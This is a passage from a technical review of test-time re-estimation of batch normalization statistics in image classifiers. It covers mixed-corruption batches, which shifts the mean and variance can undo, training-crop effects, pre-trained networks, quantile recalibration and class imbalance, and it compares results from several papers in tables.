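This is strong evidence that the gain comes from a shared corruption, because only the grouping of images into batches changed, while the corruptions, network and method stayed the same. But the result covers only one network on one dataset, and other researchers reached a more favourable conclusion.

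### Evidence that some of the gain survives

Nado and colleagues mixed 5 and then 19 corruption types in batches of 500, on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. They found that re-estimating the normalization statistics was sensitive to mixing but still outperformed using the training statistics, even with all 19 types. They published these results as plots, without exact figures.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the two groups measured. Schneider and colleagues measured error, while the main result of Nado and colleagues is about calibration, with accuracy and Brier score in an appendix. Pooling can help calibration without helping accuracy. It inflates the variance, as in the example where the variance rose to 10, and dividing by a larger standard deviation makes the activations smaller. Smaller activations usually lead to less confident predictions, which can improve calibration because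 networks tend to be overconfident on corrupted images.

Severity may matter too. The shuffled ImageNet-C contains both mildly and severely corrupted images. The training statistics suit the mildly corrupted images fairly well, but normalizing with pooled statistics corrects them for damage they don't have. Losses on these images could then offset gains on the severely corrupted ones.

Hu, Uzunbas and colleagues (2021), in *MixNorm*, give the numbers missing from the plots, at least for severity 5. They noted that earlier tests assumed large batches and a single type of corruption, and they dropped both assumptions. For the mixed test, they shuffled all 15 corruption types together and compared their method, MixNorm, with Tent, the standard form of entropy minimization, which normalizes with batch statistics and also adjusts the affine parameters.

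MixNorm computes a separate mean and variance for each image. It computes local statistics over the image and one randomly cropped or flipped copy, then blends them with running statistics, which start at the training values and move slightly with every test image. For mixed CIFAR-10-C, the local statistics get a weight of 20%. In the example with means of +3 and −3, an image with a local mean of 3 gets a blended mean of 0.6 when the running mean is 0, which removes a fifth of its shift. The table gives error rates at the largest batch size for each dataset.

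| Dataset and network | Images per batch | Tent, single corruption | Tent, mixed | MixNorm, single corruption | MixNorm, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, 28 layers | 200 | 18.6% | 33.1% | 21.9% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C, 40 layers | 200 | 12.1% | 16.4% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 64 | 62.7% | 86.1% | 74.4% | 78.9% |

In a later replication, Guha Majumdar and Saha measured the missing baseline for the 28-layer network, an error of 43.5% without adaptation. Their Tent error at severity 5 was 18.58%, which matches the earlier result to two decimals, so the two groups almost certainly used the same network and settings. Tent lowers the error by about 25 points on single-corruption batches and about 10 on mixed ones. On CIFAR-10-C, mixing thus removes more than half of the gain but leaves a useful part.

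The results on ImageNet-C are much worse. Tent's error rises to 86.1%, and MixNorm beats it with settings that barely adapt. Each image gets a weight of one millionth in MixNorm's running statistics, so after all 50,000 images they are still 95% training statistics. When MixNorm normalizes an image, that image's own statistics get a weight of only 5%. Some of Tent's error may come from its changes to the affine parameters, which can go wrong on mixed data for separate reasons. Even so, the result agrees with the shuffled test by Schneider and colleagues, in which pooled batch statistics also did little for accuracy on ImageNet-C.

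### Does a common shift explain the difference?

If re-estimation on mixed batches corrects only the shared part of the shift, then CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 should have a large shared part and ImageNet-C a small one. Hu and colleagues came close to testing this for CIFAR-10-C. One variant of their method used only running statistics, updated with a weight of 0.001 on each new image. These reflect roughly the last thousand images of a shuffled stream, which include all 15 corruptions, so they aren't specific to any one corruption. Using them instead of fixed training statistics lowered error from 50.5% to 38.5%. Adding a 20% weight on each image's own statistics lowered it further, to 32.0%.

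The starting value of 50.5% is odd, because the unadapted network should have the same 43.5% error in any order. The affine parameters may have continued to change in that variant, which would have made the baseline worse. Measured from 43.5%, the common correction reduces error by 5 percentage points instead of 12. Either way it helps, as the explanation predicts, and image-specific statistics add a benefit that it can't provide.

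Increasing the batch size from 32 to 200 images reduced Tent's error on the 28-layer network from 20.7% to 18.6% when each batch contained a single corruption, but made almost no difference on mixed batches (33.2% and 33.1%). A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of the pooled statistics, but those statistics still aren't right for any one corruption. Larger batches did help a ResNet-50 on mixed ImageNet-C in *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), though Tent still did worse than when it adapted to each corruption separately.

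There is no direct measurement of how much of the shift is common across corruptions. Schneider and colleagues could have calculated it from the statistics they computed for all 95 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C, but they did not report it. The explanation accounts well for the accuracy results on CIFAR-10-C. It remains plausible for ImageNet-C if the advantage Nado and colleagues saw there was mostly in calibration.

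### One model on sorted and shuffled batches

Li Combeau and colleagues tested the same adapted models on both kinds of batch. They study a classifier that has to keep working on old kinds of images (domains), such as those from earlier cameras, while unlabelled images arrive from a new camera. Four of their six benchmarks use corruptions, one uses artistic styles, and one uses different subclasses of the same broad classes.

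They propose two test protocols. In the test-batch protocol, images from all domains are shuffled together, and each batch supplies its own statistics. In the batch-independent protocol, the statistics come from the earlier preview of the new domain, so no prediction depends on the other images in its batch. For reference, they also ran the adapted models on single-domain batches. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six benchmarks and two adaptation methods, Tent and the more recent ROID. In the replay column, the network's later training included 200 stored images from older domains.

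| Source of the statistics | No replay | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation (stored during training) | 43.4% | 58.3% |
| Test batch, one domain | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| Test batch, mixed domains | 53.9% | 58.0% |
| Preview of the new domain | 41.9% | 44.4% |

For the same model, sorting the batches by domain improves the result by 7.0 points without replay and 2.7 points with it. Compared with no adaptation, adapting on mixed batches improves the result by 10.5 points without replay but worsens it by 0.3 points with replay.

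The common-shift explanation accounts for this. Without replay, the stored statistics follow whichever domain the network learned last, so they are wrong for most test images, and even an average pooled across domains is better. With replay, the stored statistics already describe a mixture of the trained domains, so pooling the test images adds little. Adapting on mixed batches helps when the stored statistics are far from the average of the test images, even if that average suits no single domain.

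On ImageNet-C, without replay, the effect of mixing depended heavily on which corruptions were in the test set. When it contained only Gaussian and shot noise, mixing hardly reduced accuracy on shot noise, which was 44.7% with its own statistics and 43.7% with those of the mixed batch. When the test set contained three types of noise and defocus blur, accuracy on the blurred images fell from 28.5% with their own statistics to 20.3% with mixed ones. Accuracy on the noisy images was 23.5%, compared with 42.5% for a network that had not adapted. Accuracy on the contrast corruption fell from 29.8% to 10.0% when it was tested with eleven other corruptions.

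The new corruption's share of the test images also fell over these rounds, from about four fifths to about a quarter, so variety was not the only thing that changed. But share alone can't explain the pattern. Gaussian noise still scored 40.5% when it shared a test set with shot noise, though it made up only a fifth of the images. The three noise types did far worse when mixed with blur, though they made up over two fifths of the images, because noise and blur can't share statistics the way similar corruptions can.

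One way to avoid pooling is to identify each image's domain. Li Combeau and colleagues propose DOSE, which records the typical pixel and early-layer statistics of each domain, compares every test image with these records, and normalizes the image according to the domains it most resembles. With statistics that don't depend on the test batch, DOSE scored 55.8% without replay and 61.6% with it, ahead of no adaptation in both cases. It identified the right domain for 97% of images on a benchmark of clean images and strong corruptions, but for only 27% where the domains differed by subclass, with chance at 25%. However, DOSE still needs sorted images before the test, because it can record a domain's statistics only when that domain arrives by itself.

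### Where images share a corruption

Whether mixed batches matter in practice depends on how images reach a system. Schneider and colleagues argue that for "many (but not all)" applications the usual benchmark rules are too strict, because they treat every image's corruption as new to the network. A hospital's scanner produces images with the same peculiarities all day. On an inspection line, a change in lighting or dirt on the lens affects every product that passes. A self-driving car in a sandstorm or hailstorm receives a long series of images with the same corruption. In such cases unlabelled examples of the corruption are plentiful, and the standard score understates how robust the network could be.

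Nado and colleagues add that large services already process images in batches of hundreds or thousands to use their hardware efficiently. When a company runs copies of a model in many places, each copy may also see data specific to its location.

Hu and colleagues note that fast production systems often process one image at a time and can't delay a prediction to collect more. Maharana and colleagues likewise call it unrealistic to rely on the batch size at test time. These are reasonable points, but even large batches can mix corruptions, as they do in a central service that collects photos from thousands of phones.

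Knowing the source of each image may matter more than how the images arrive. A hospital server that receives scans from twelve machines gets a mixed stream, but each file normally records which machine produced it. The server can therefore keep separate statistics for each machine, even if nobody knows what is wrong with any of them. Judging by the test with stored statistics, a few hundred images per machine would be enough while the machine's condition stays the same. An app that receives anonymous uploads has no such record. Li Combeau and colleagues assume that the domain of a test image is unknown, which fits the app better than the hospital.

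Researchers now test on mixed batches more often. *MoETTA* (2025) defines a mixed-domain setting, where a batch can contain images from several distributions, and calls it more realistic than the conventional one. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) argues that mixed domains make a more rigorous and practical test. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) varies how many corruptions share a batch of 64, and *MixTTA* (2026) includes mixed corruptions among its regular tests. All four papers propose methods meant to cope with such batches, which gives the researchers a reason to favour the setting, just as those behind the 2020 papers had a reason to favour sorted batches. The premise about deployment holds for some systems but not others. Both sides argue mainly from plausible examples, and a count of how real systems group their images would do more to settle the matter.

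### Adapted and unadapted networks in one ranking

Schneider and colleagues propose that papers report scores for partial and full adaptation alongside the standard unadapted score. However, they also compare across these conditions, describing an adapted network at 45.4 mCE as almost seven points better than the best unadapted one, at 52.3. Nado and colleagues similarly present their 60.28 mCE as the best result for any model without extra data augmentation or changes to training.

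Comparing adapted networks with unadapted ones can mislead. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 62.2 with adaptation, so in a single list it would rank above a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial noise, which scores 63.4 without adaptation. Under equal conditions, the specially trained network has a much lower mCE, at 63.4 against 76.7 without adaptation and 53.6 against 62.2 with it. The ordinary network would rank higher in the single list only because it had access to a sorted batch.

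Leaving out adapted scores would also hide that adaptation can change which network scores better. Without adaptation, AssembleNet has a slightly lower mCE (52.3) than the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix (53.6). With adaptation, the ResNet-50 is better, at 45.4 compared with 50.1 for AssembleNet. The adapted scores are the right basis for choosing a network for an inspection line with one camera, but not for the photo app.

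Li Combeau and colleagues take the stricter view that normalizing with the test batch is itself adaptation to the test data. They forbid it for every method in their main protocol, and when they allow it, they give all methods the same statistics. That is a sound rule for comparing methods, though reporting each condition in a separate column would achieve much the same on ImageNet-C. An adapted score should also be reported with the number of corruptions that shared a batch, since that number alone can reverse the ranking of two networks.

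## Which image changes a mean and a variance can undo

Re-estimation can fail even when every image in a batch has the same corruption. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, worked out which changes it can reverse. As in the earlier fog example, it exactly removes a change that turns every activation $x$ in a channel into

$$\tilde{x}=a\,x+b,$$

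where $a$ is positive and both numbers are the same for every image and every position in the grid. Different channels can have different $a$ and $b$, because each has its own statistics, but within a channel one pair must fit the whole batch. Sorting images by corruption makes them more alike in this respect, but it does nothing about differences between positions.

### Changes that come close to this form

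Real corruptions leave a remainder, so that $\tilde{x}=ax+b+\varepsilon$. Burns and Steinhardt bound how far the corrected value $\hat{x}$ can be from the original. For a channel with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a remainder that averages zero, never exceeds $r$ and is uncorrelated with $x$,

$$|\hat{x}-x|\;\le\;2|x|\,\delta+\frac{r}{a}\,(1+2\delta),\qquad \delta=\frac{r}{a\sigma}<1 .$$

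With $\sigma=1$, $x=1$ and $r=0.1$, the error is at most 0.32 if the corruption leaves the spread unchanged ($a=1$). If the corruption halves the spread ($a=0.5$), the bound rises to 0.68 because restoring the spread also magnifies the remainder.

Burns and Steinhardt explain why many corruptions fit this form fairly well by treating each channel as a detector for some pattern. Suppose a network associates green with frogs, and every image in the batch has a green tint. A somewhat green image is no longer evidence of a frog, though a very green one still is. Subtracting the new mean makes that adjustment. Blur weakens edges, so an edge detector's outputs move towards zero. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation restores them to the scale the next layer was trained on.

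Noise is a less obvious case because it changes each pixel by a different random amount. But a filter for fine detail responds to noise all over the picture. After the nonlinear function between layers cuts off the negative values, these responses raise the channel's average by a similar amount everywhere. That may be why adaptation gave the largest gains on noise in CIFAR-10-C.

Updating the mean and variance corrects little when the viewpoint or background is new, because the activations change differently for each object. A chair seen from below activates different channels in different places than a chair seen from the front, and a teapot's activations change in another way. Over a batch of many objects these changes largely cancel, so the new statistics are close to the old ones.

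Burns and Steinhardt also point to style transfer, which repaints a photo in the style of another picture. Matching the batch normalization statistics of two images is enough to transfer style between them, so re-estimating the statistics at test time could amount to giving the test images the style of the training set. Earlier research found that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. Burns and Steinhardt therefore predict large gains when texture or style changes and small gains when something more abstract changes.

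If the texture account is right, a network that relies less on texture should gain less from re-estimation. Results from Schneider and colleagues give this prediction mixed support. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, which discourage reliance on texture, gained 7.9 points of accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 11.5 for an ordinary one. But a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial noise gained only 7.6 points, so the smaller gain could come from robustness in general. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, the network trained on stylized images gained slightly more than the ordinary one (4.4 points compared with 3.9).

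### A border that every image shares

Burns and Steinhardt use a channel with two positions to show how differences between positions cause problems. The first position, $x_1$, depends on the class. It is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean 2 for class −1 or 6 for class +1, and the two classes are equally common. The second, $x_2$, is background, with mean 4 and variance 1. The classifier predicts +1 when $x_1$ is above 4, and it is correct 97.7% of the time.

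Now a border sets $x_2$ to 0 in every image. This has no effect on $x_1$, so the unadapted classifier is as accurate as before. The mean over both positions, however, falls from 4 to 2. Re-estimation compensates by turning $x_1$ into

$$\tilde{x}_1=\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}\,(x_1-2)+4,$$

where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ are the standard deviations before and after the change. The centre of class −1, at $x_1=2$, lands on 4, exactly on the decision boundary, whatever the standard deviations are. The classifier now gets half of that class wrong, and its overall accuracy drops to 75%.

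Burns and Steinhardt ran the same test on real images by blacking out a border a quarter of the image wide on each side, which leaves 25% of the picture. With the training statistics, the border lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 65.0%, and re-estimating the statistics lowered it further to 52.5%. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the border lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 22.6%, and re-estimation lowered it to 11.8%.

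Activation maps from the networks show the same mechanism as the two-position example. With the training statistics, activations in the middle of the image kept a suitable scale. Re-estimating the statistics shifted those activations to compensate for the border. The border was darker than normal in the first normalization layer and brighter in a channel of the twenty-first, but in both cases the correction distorted activations in the part of the image containing the object.

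A border this wide is an extreme case, but letterboxed video and scans with dark margins have the same structure. The $ax+b$ condition predicts this failure because the border and the centre need different values of $a$ and $b$. The texture account would not predict it, since a black border is hardly an abstract change.

### Why cropping in training causes losses on clean images

A milder version of the border problem occurs on ordinary test images. Training code for CIFAR-10 commonly adds four black pixels to each side of an image and crops the result to a random window of the original size. Most training images therefore have a black strip along an edge. Test images don't, so the strips affect only the stored statistics and not those computed from the test batch.

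In one channel of the first normalization layer, Burns and Steinhardt found a spike of activations near 0.5 that came from the padding. The spike disappeared on uncropped images, which lowered the channel's mean. Re-estimating the mean then raised all the other activations, although nothing was wrong with them.

Their numerical example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose the values for one class come in two equal groups, centred at −9 and −1, each with variance 1, and the classifier recognizes the class by values below 0. At test time the group at −9 grows to three quarters of the images. The values themselves are as easy to classify as before, but the mean falls from −5 to −7 and the variance from 17 to 13. Matching the old mean and variance moves the smaller group's centre from −1 to

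$$\sqrt{17/13}\,\times(-1+7)-5\approx 1.9,$$

so the classifier now gets most of that group wrong.

The fix is to apply the training augmentation to the test images, compute the statistics on the augmented images, and use those statistics to classify the originals. The table shows the accuracy that Burns and Steinhardt measured with and without this fix. They used a 40-layer network for the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet sets and a ResNet-50 for the rest.

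| Test images | No adaptation | Re-estimated | Re-estimated with training augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 92.8% | 94.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 63.8% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3% | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7% | 40.1% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1% | 46.9% | 43.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2% | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |

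The augmentation removes nearly all of the loss on clean images, which is good evidence that the crops caused that loss. The crops probably also contribute, along with sampling error, to the small losses on mild corruptions.

However, the repair lowers accuracy on ImageNet-C and Stylized ImageNet, probably because the usual ImageNet crop enlarges a random part of the picture instead of adding a black strip. Enlarging an image smooths its fine texture, so the statistics reflect a somewhat different corruption from the one in the test images. Anyone using the method would have to check which version suits the training recipe.

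### Accuracy on style changes and natural photographs

Stylized ImageNet repaints ImageNet photos in the textures of other pictures. Adaptation raises accuracy on it by 3.1 points, a relative gain of 43%, but the adapted network still gets nine images in ten wrong. Accuracy improves, as the style account predicts, but correcting each channel's mean and variance undoes only a small part of a strong change in style.

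ImageNet-R tests style with paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. All eight networks that Schneider and colleagues tested on it gained 1.8 to 5.3 points. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) measured a similar improvement when they compared adaptation methods in *Tempora*.

Three other sets contain natural photographs. ImageNet-V2 is a new collection that follows the original ImageNet procedure. ObjectNet shows objects from new viewpoints and on new backgrounds. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photos selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. The table shows accuracy on these sets and on ImageNet-R, using a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet-A and a ResNet-50 for the rest.

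| Dataset | Measured by | No adaptation | Re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | Schneider and colleagues | 36.2% | 40.1% |
| ImageNet-R | Sreeram and colleagues | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| ObjectNet | Schneider and colleagues | 21.8% | 24.0% |
| ImageNet-A | Nado and colleagues | 1.80% | 1.87% |
| ImageNet-V2 | Sreeram and colleagues | 63.2% | 62.6% |
| ImageNet-V2 | Burns and Steinhardt | 63.2% | 60.9% |
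| ImageNet-V2 | Nado and colleagues | 62.0% | 58.3% |

Plain re-estimation did not help on ImageNet-V2 in any of the studies. The losses in the table range from 0.6 to 3.7 points, but Schneider and colleagues found no loss with large enough batches. Sampling error in small batches probably explains some of this variation. Cropping may also contribute, since using the training augmentation turned the 2.3-point loss in Burns and Steinhardt's test into a 0.6-point gain.

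Adaptation has nothing to correct on ImageNet-V2, even though ResNet-50 scores 13 points lower there than on ImageNet. Schneider and colleagues cite a re-analysis that attributes most of the gap to a statistical bias in how the collectors selected images. In that re-analysis, accounting for the bias reduced the gap from 11.7 points to 3.6. If the images are mainly harder, with no shared change in appearance, the channel statistics should stay about the same.

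On ImageNet-A, Nado and colleagues describe re-estimating the statistics as better than keeping the training statistics, and suggest that the training statistics may not represent such unusual photos. But the difference in accuracy is about five images out of 7,500, too few to support any explanation. Schneider and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's error stayed above 99% and concluded that correct statistics cannot repair this kind of shift.

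Another suggested reason for the small gain on ObjectNet, besides the lack of a systematic shift, is that the network may have learned the wrong features, such as ones that depend on a familiar viewpoint. Sorting the photos by viewpoint or background would help distinguish these explanations, because it should improve re-estimation if the main problem is the lack of a shared shift but do little if the problem is the features. Networks with group normalization and Fixup reached 29.2% and 28.5% on ObjectNet, well ahead of the adapted network.

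These comparisons are not perfectly controlled, because ImageNet-R has only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and ObjectNet shares 109. Class frequencies therefore change along with the images, which also affects the statistics. As predicted, though, the gains are largest on artificial corruptions, modest on changes in style, and small or absent on natural photographs.

### Networks pre-trained on very large datasets

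Re-estimation also stops helping on ImageNet-C when the network was trained on enough varied images. The table lists the mCE that Schneider and colleagues measured for ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet, and for three networks from SimCLRv2, a method that first trains a network without labels.

| Network | Pre-training | No adaptation | Re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | none | 66.6 | 56.7 |
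| ResNeXt-101 | 3.5 billion Instagram photos | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, wider | 3.5 billion Instagram photos | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLRv2 | 72.4 | 68.0 |
| ResNet-101 | SimCLRv2 | 66.6 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-152 | SimCLRv2 | 63.7 | 64.2 |

Nado and colleagues got a similar result with Noisy Student, a network trained partly on 300 million web images. It did worse on ImageNet-C with test-batch statistics than with its training statistics. They suggest that such a large collection contains many images resembling the corrupted ones, so the training statistics already reflect them, and that a small test batch provides less information.

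Schneider and colleagues propose instead that pre-training removes the difference in mean and variance between clean and corrupted images. On this explanation the useful information is in the weights, rather than in the stored statistics as Nado and colleagues suggest. The Instagram networks fit Schneider and colleagues' explanation better, because they were trained further on ImageNet after the Instagram photos and their stored statistics therefore probably describe ImageNet pictures. Measuring how far corruption moves the statistics of a pre-trained network would help to decide between the two explanations.

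The amount of training data can't be the only factor. SimCLRv2 pre-trains on ImageNet itself, yet adaptation improved its mCE by 4.4 points with the 50-layer network and worsened it by 0.5 with the 152-layer one. Network size alone doesn't explain the loss, because an ordinary ResNet-152 gained 11.3 points. Something about how a network learns its features seems to matter, but these experiments don't identify what.

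Pre-trained networks can still benefit from some kinds of adaptation. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), Rusak, Schneider and colleagues adapted networks by training them on their own predictions, mostly changing the affine parameters. This lowered the mCE of the smaller Instagram-trained network from 51.7 to 40.9. New means and variances alone were not enough to achieve this improvement.

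### Matching the whole distribution

Two distributions can have the same mean and variance and very different shapes. *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* presents a method that matches the whole shape, one channel at a time. Before deployment, it runs 10,000 training images through the network and stores 101 percentiles, from the minimum to the maximum, of each channel's values after normalization. For each test batch, it computes the same percentiles and maps every value to the corresponding place in the training distribution. A value $x$ between the test percentiles $p_j^T$ and $p_{j+1}^T$ becomes

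$$p_j^S+\frac{x-p_j^T}{p_{j+1}^T-p_j^T}\,\bigl(p_{j+1}^S-p_j^S\bigr),$$

where $S$ marks the training percentiles. If the 60th and 61st percentiles are 2.0 and 2.4 in the test batch and 0.5 and 0.6 in training, a value of 2.1 is a quarter of the way along its interval and becomes 0.525.

The paper proves that, in a simplified network with one hidden layer, this recovers the original values exactly when corruption applies any increasing function to each unit. Re-estimation manages that only when the function has the form $ax+b$. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and batches of 512, the results were:

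| Severity | No adaptation | Re-estimated | Quantile recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 41.6% | 53.1% | 54.4% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 32.9% | 34.2% |

At severities 3 and 5, re-estimating the mean and variance achieves about 90% of the improvement that quantile recalibration does. The extra benefit of quantile recalibration varies by corruption. At severity 3, switching to it from re-estimation raised accuracy from 43.2% to 47.4% on shot noise but lowered it from 42.3% to 39.6% on Gaussian blur. Rescaling cannot restore the detail that blur destroys, and neither method helped on defocus blur, where accuracy was 38.0% without adaptation, 37.2% with re-estimation and 35.1% with quantile recalibration.

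On CIFAR-100-C with batches of 128, quantile recalibration was worse than re-estimation by 0.7 to 1.3 points at every severity tested. Its accuracy also depends on how many percentiles it uses. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, also with batches of 128, using 11 percentiles instead of 101 lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 27.0%, below the 32.5% of ordinary re-estimation.

The method's clearer advantage is that it works without batch normalization. With batches of 512 at severity 5, it raised the accuracy of a group-normalized ResNet-50 from 32.6% to 37.3%, and that of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, from 40.6% to 45.9%. For the transformer, adaptation had to be limited to the upper half of the network. At severity 3, adapting the upper half gave 63.7% accuracy, while adapting every block gave 36.3%.

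Quantile recalibration applies one function to all images and positions in a channel, so it still assumes that they share the same shift. The published tests use batches with a single corruption, so they do not show what happens when that assumption fails. *Adapt in the Wild* argues that each distribution should ideally have its own statistics, which applies to percentiles as much as to means.

In the two-position border example, matching percentiles would do more harm than matching the mean. The zeros from the border fill almost exactly the lower half of the distribution, so nearly every value of $x_1$ moves above the training median of 4. The classifier would then get about 98% of class −1 wrong, instead of half.

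The function also has to be increasing. In a photographic negative, the output of an edge filter changes sign. If light-to-dark and dark-to-light edges are equally common, the channel's distribution doesn't change, so the change of sign can't be detected from its percentiles or its mean and variance.

Matching channels one at a time also ignores how they vary together. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) trains a "decorruptor" that transforms the test images so that the joint distribution of the classifier's features matches the one for the training images. This improved both convolutional networks and transformers, but the decorruptor has to be trained, whereas re-estimating the mean and variance takes one forward pass.

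Even a perfect match of the joint distribution would not guarantee correct answers. Burns and Steinhardt point out that the features of all test images together can match those of the training images while the features of each class do not. The theory researchers often cite for such methods bounds the test error by the sum of the training error, a measure of the difference between the distributions, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both. This combined error depends on the test labels, which the method does not use. If it is zero, the underlying inequality is only that the test error is at most the training error plus the gap between the two errors, which is true of any classifier.

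## What happens when the classes in a batch are unbalanced

Features can match overall but not within each class, and the simplest cause is a change in the mix of classes. A channel's mean depends on what the images show as well as on how they are damaged. In the earlier frog example, subtracting the new mean correctly removed a green tint. But a batch containing only frogs also raises the mean of a channel that responds to green, and subtracting that mean removes the evidence that they are frogs. Re-estimation makes the same correction in both cases because the tint and the frogs can shift the mean in the same way.

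### A worked example with two classes

Burns and Steinhardt show the effect with a single feature. Class −1 is centred at −2 and class +1 at +2, both with variance 1, and the classifier separates them at 0. When the classes are equally common, the overall mean is 0 and the classifier misclassifies 2.3% of images.

Now class −1 rises to 7/8 of the data. The images of each class look the same as before, so the error of the unadapted classifier stays at 2.3%. The overall mean, however, becomes

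$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times(-2)+\tfrac{1}{8}\times 2=-1.5 .$$

Re-estimation adds 1.5 to every value to bring the mean back to 0. This moves the centre of class −1 to −0.5 and the centre of class +1 to 3.5. About 31% of class −1 now falls on the wrong side of the boundary, and the overall error rises to 27%. Correcting the variance as well leaves the error at 27%, because multiplying the values by a positive number doesn't change their signs.

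If class −1 makes up a fraction $p$ of the data, its centre moves to $-4(1-p)$. A mild imbalance raises the overall error only slightly, to 3.6% at $p=0.6$, but the error reaches 12% at $p=0.75$ and 50% when every image belongs to class −1. All of the increase comes from the common class. The error on the rare class falls, from 2.3% when the classes are balanced to 0.02% at $p=7/8$.

### Tests with only some of the classes

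Burns and Steinhardt tested the effect of class imbalance on CIFAR-10-C by keeping only images from the first few classes, while the network could still predict any of the ten. Accuracy with re-estimated statistics fell as they removed classes, dropping below 50% when only one class was left.

Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, ran a similar test with a 26-layer network and batches of 500, choosing the classes at random. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5.

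| Classes in the batch | Clean, no adaptation | Clean, re-estimated | Severity 5, no adaptation | Severity 5, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 19.9% | 59.2% | 17.0% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 62.8% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| 5 | 94.9% | 79.7% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| 10 | 93.5% | 91.9% | 53.1% | 78.3% |

Clean images have almost no corruption to correct, so the accuracy losses come mainly from the class mix. On severely corrupted images, re-estimation compensates for some of the corruption but still loses accuracy to the class imbalance. The gain and loss cancel out when a batch contains somewhere between three and five classes.

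As in the two-class example, accuracy fell most for the most common class. It fell less for classes that were rare or missing from the batch, and rose slightly for some of them.

### Why the deeper layers are more sensitive

Early layers respond to edges and colours, which occur in every class, while later layers respond to patterns specific to a few classes. Burns and Steinhardt therefore expected most of the damage to come from the later layers. When they kept the training statistics in the last 16 of their network's 37 batch normalization layers and re-estimated the rest, accuracy stayed high even with a single class per batch. Keeping the training statistics in the first layers instead did not help. The pattern was similar on TinyImageNet-C, but the difference between the two choices was smaller.

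Vianna and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. In the last layers of a well-trained network, the images of each class form a tight cluster, and the clusters lie in roughly perpendicular directions. If a batch contains only one class, subtracting its mean moves that cluster straight towards its decision boundary, while the other clusters barely move relative to their own boundaries. In the early layers the clusters overlap, so the mean of one class is close to the mean of all the classes.

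Leaving the later layers unadapted may reduce accuracy only slightly on balanced batches. Benz and colleagues kept nearly all of the gain on CIFAR-10-C when they adapted only the first third of ResNet-56. It is hard to choose where to stop adapting, because the best layer may differ between networks and no labels are available at test time to find it.

### Lasting imbalance and class-ordered streams

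A batch can be unbalanced for two reasons. In a lasting imbalance, some classes are more common throughout the test stream, as pneumonia is in January. In a class-ordered stream, every class may be equally common overall, but images of the same class arrive close together, as they do in video.

In *DELTA*, Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023) tested the two cases separately. To create a lasting imbalance, they made the most common class 10, 20 or 1,000 times as frequent as the rarest and shuffled the images. To create class order, they divided the images of each class unevenly among ten consecutive parts of the stream. The table shows accuracy at severity 5.

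| Method and test stream | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, balanced | 53.5% | 18.0% |
| Re-estimated, balanced and shuffled | 64.6% | 31.5% |
| Re-estimated, 20-to-1 imbalance, shuffled | 64.2% | 31.4% |
| Re-estimated, balanced, moderate class order | 49.0% | 19.2% |
| Re-estimated, balanced, strong class order | 35.2% | 12.1% |

On CIFAR-100-C, ordering the images by class more than erased the gain from re-estimation, while lasting imbalance lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Even with the 1,000-to-1 imbalance, re-estimation scored 31.1% on ImageNet-C. But these imbalances were milder than they sound, because frequencies fell gradually across many classes. With the 20-to-1 imbalance, the most common of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100-C made up only about 3% of the images, compared with 7/8 in the two-class example. Zhao and colleagues also averaged accuracy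 over classes, which gives little weight to losses on the most common ones. Their result shows that a long tail of rare classes does little harm, but it is weak evidence about a medical test with two outcomes.

A class-ordered stream and a lasting class imbalance need different fixes. In a class-ordered stream, statistics gathered over a longer period cover more classes, and shuffling solves the problem completely if all the images are available in advance. When the imbalance is lasting, a longer period gives a more precise estimate of the same skewed mean.

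A fixed blend of training and batch statistics limits the loss of accuracy from unbalanced classes but may not improve on the unadapted model. *Un-Mixing Test-Time Normalization Statistics* (Tomar, Vray and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy on class-ordered CIFAR-10-C of 56.5% without adaptation, 24.0% with batch statistics and 55.6% with a blend. Several groups have therefore designed more complex methods.

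### NOTE: correcting each image separately

*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) classifies each image without using batch statistics. Its instance-aware batch normalization layer starts from stored statistics and corrects them for each image, but only where the image's own statistics differ greatly from the stored ones.

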